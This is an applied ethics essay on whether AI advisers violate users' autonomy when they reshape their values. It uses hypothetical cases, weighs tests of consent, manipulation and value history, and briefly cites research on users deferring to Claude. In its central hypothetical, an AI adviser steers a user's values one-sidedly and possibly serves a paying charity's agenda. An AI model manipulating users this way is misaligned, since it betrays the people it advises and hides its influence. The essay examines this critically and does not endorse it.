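Suppose a woman of thirty-four asks a chatbot whether she should have a baby. On Akhlaghi's view, because she asked for advice, the chatbot can tell her about fertility, money and what surveys of parents have found. But it would infringe her right if it assured her that she would love motherhood or that she would regret it. If she had asked only for a recipe, it should not raise the subject of children.

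A chatbot also influences far more people than Charlie does. If a million people asked the same system this question in a year and its slight pessimism changed one decision in a hundred, ten thousand people would live very different lives. Each of their conversations might have been reasonable. The pessimism would show only in the totals, which the developer can examine but users can't.

If an AI adviser refused to discuss such choices, a frightened user might give up a change that she had good reason to want. The adviser could instead describe both options with equal care and ask what draws her to each. It could argue more firmly when other people's lives are at stake, as when a user wants to find out how committing violence would change him.

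Neither right fits Karin's year very well, though. Akhlaghi and Silver both write about a person who faces a transformative choice and decides. Akhlaghi explicitly sets aside transformations that are unintended consequences of something the person did. Karin never faced such a choice, so the adviser didn't stop her from making one or force her to.

### Can a person agree to be manipulated?

If argument can infringe a right, manipulation surely can. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). But people sometimes ask for it, as when a smoker pays a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgusting to him. According to *Psychological Manipulation, Hypnosis, and Suggestion* (2015), hypnosis and manipulation both make people more suggestible, but a hypnotised person enters that state freely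 and can leave it at will. On this view, the smoker remains in control in a way that Elsa does not.

Requested nudges raise the same question. A nudge changes the way a choice is presented to influence what someone does, without forcing them. For instance, employers can nudge staff to save by enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out. The political theorist Martin Wilkinson took eight years to join a pension scheme and says he would have been glad of such a default. He thinks that if people agree to a nudge, it may manipulate them without violating their autonomy.

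A person can consent to being manipulated even if manipulation has to be hidden, as some philosophers believe. They can agree to a kind of trick without knowing when it will come, as people do when they buy a ticket to a magic show.

*How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch, 2023) helps explain why a request makes a difference. Enoch distinguishes sovereignty, which is having the final say, from non-alienation, which is living by one's deep commitments. A man on a diet who gives in to a dessert has the final say but acts against his commitments, and if his son takes the plate away, he keeps to his diet but loses his say. A nudge can leave both intact, since a diner steered towards the salad by the cafeteria could still have taken the chips. But Enoch thinks it breaks the connection between them, because the diner's own control does not explain why she eats as she would wish to. He compares this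 to knowledge. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief, but only by luck.

A request can restore much of that connection. If the man had asked his son to take away any dessert that came near him, his own decision would help explain why he kept to his diet.

However, the smoker and the dieter want help with commitments they already have, and they can judge the help by those commitments afterwards. Suppose Karin had asked the adviser to use guilt and flattery until she cared about strangers as much as about her father. Her request might mean that the company did not wrong her. But she would gain no insight into why strangers matter, and the guilt and flattery could make it harder for her to stop the process. A hypnotist who slipped in a suggestion to keep booking sessions would be going beyond what the smoker asked for, and an adviser could do the same less visibly.

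Sharma and colleagues found that some users asked Claude to take charge, calling it "Master" and asking its permission for everyday decisions. The researchers do not regard deference as harmful in itself, since adults sometimes choose relationships in which they give up authority. They see more potential for harm when people defer without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

### Learning where a value came from

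The philosopher John Christman would judge a value by its history. In his 1991 version of the test, which Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire under these conditions:

1. She did not resist the way it developed when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Nothing that inhibits self-reflection explains her lack of resistance.
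3. Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman himself pointed out a problem with this version in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). A woman might love playing the piano but hate the way her teacher taught her. She would have resisted the process, yet her love of playing seems to be her own.

The version he published in 2009 avoids this. As *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes it, a person must be competent to reflect on her values and act on them. She must also be someone who would not be alienated from a value if she reflected on it in light of how she came to hold it. She is alienated from a value if she feels and judges that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. The reflection must be undistorted and take place under a variety of conditions. The pianist meets these requirements because she can include the awful teacher in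 her life story and still want to play.

This test is more demanding than asking whether someone is glad of a change. Karin is glad, but she has never seen a full record of the year. Suppose the company gave her one, and she found that the adviser had brought up her father's rent on sixty evenings and made the case for family loyalty on four. She might feel that someone had deliberately steered her, or she might decide that the arguments were good and that she would have wanted to hear them anyway.

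Quante finds Christman's idea of alienation ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, the test is too weak, because it rules out a value only when rejecting it would nearly tear the person apart. If any unease counts, almost nobody is autonomous. He prefers to treat people as autonomous by default and to ask for a justification only when someone raises a specific challenge. This suits ordinary life, where people don't investigate how a neighbour came to love gardening. In Karin's case, the sixty evenings against four would be reasonable grounds for a challenge.

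A deeper problem is that the influence that produced a value may also have shaped the judgement a person uses to assess it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains. Elsa could read a complete account of the cult's methods and admire them, because the cult taught her that they were acts of love. Christman excludes reflection distorted in this way. But someone then has to say which factors distort reflection, and the easiest way is to ask which influences are illegitimate, which is the question the test was supposed to answer.

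The test is also hypothetical, because it depends on what a person would have thought if she had reflected. Christman conceded in 1993 that accidents could affect this, and in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* he considers the worry that such tests require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. An AI company could reduce the guesswork because it may hold a record of every conversation, a more complete history than most people have had when asking how they came by their values.

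### Karin's year under each test

| Test | Verdict on Karin's year | The fact that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Valid consent | Probably fails, if the company needed permission | She may have asked only to live up to her existing standards |
| Ammann: control of the process | Mixed, and close to Finley | She could stop at any time but could not see the direction |
| Akhlaghi: discovering who one will become | Mostly does not apply | Nobody tried to stop her from making a transformative choice |
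| Silver: staying as one is | Possibly fails | She had not agreed to give up her old outlook |
| Pettigrew: how the preference formed | Probably passes, with doubts | She thought hard about the rent but heard mostly one side |
| Christman: reflection on the value's history | Probably passes | She would have to keep the value after reading the full record |

Pettigrew's entry applies his account beyond its intended scope, because he writes about unjust social pressure and Karin faced none. His surgery example is still relevant. In it, a society insistently teaches that only productive lives have value, and a seriously ill person therefore risks death in surgery rather than become unable to work. The patient is free to disagree but has hardly met another way of thinking. Karin had much more exposure to another view, because her brother disagreed with the adviser all year.

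The tests give different results partly because they can settle different questions. Consent and Silver's right bear on whether the company wronged Karin, while Christman's test bears on whether the values she holds in December are her own. A person can be wronged and still hold the resulting values as their own. Other people wrongly pressed Holt into parenthood, but Holt's love for the child is genuine. Similarly, the company may have wronged Karin by changing her without proper permission, and she may still be entitled to act on her new values. Her father could complain to the company about how it treated her, but that would not entitle him to have her bank keep paying the rent against her instructions.

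Ammann's test falls between these two groups, because control over the process bears both on what the company did and on whose values resulted. It also yields the most practical advice. If the adviser had shown Karin in April how far her values had moved and which way its arguments tended to lean, and she had chosen to continue, her case would have been much more like Daniel's than Finley's.

Suppose Karin learns in January that the malaria charity had paid the company to favour impartial concern. On Ammann's view, the payment was a reason for concern all along, as commercial incentives were in Finley's case. On Christman's view, whether her new values are her own depends on how she responds to the news. If she still thinks a stranger's child matters as much as her father does, after reading the record and talking it over with her brother, then that value is hers, even if she is angry with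 the company and cancels her subscription. The value is not hers if she now sees it as something she was sold.
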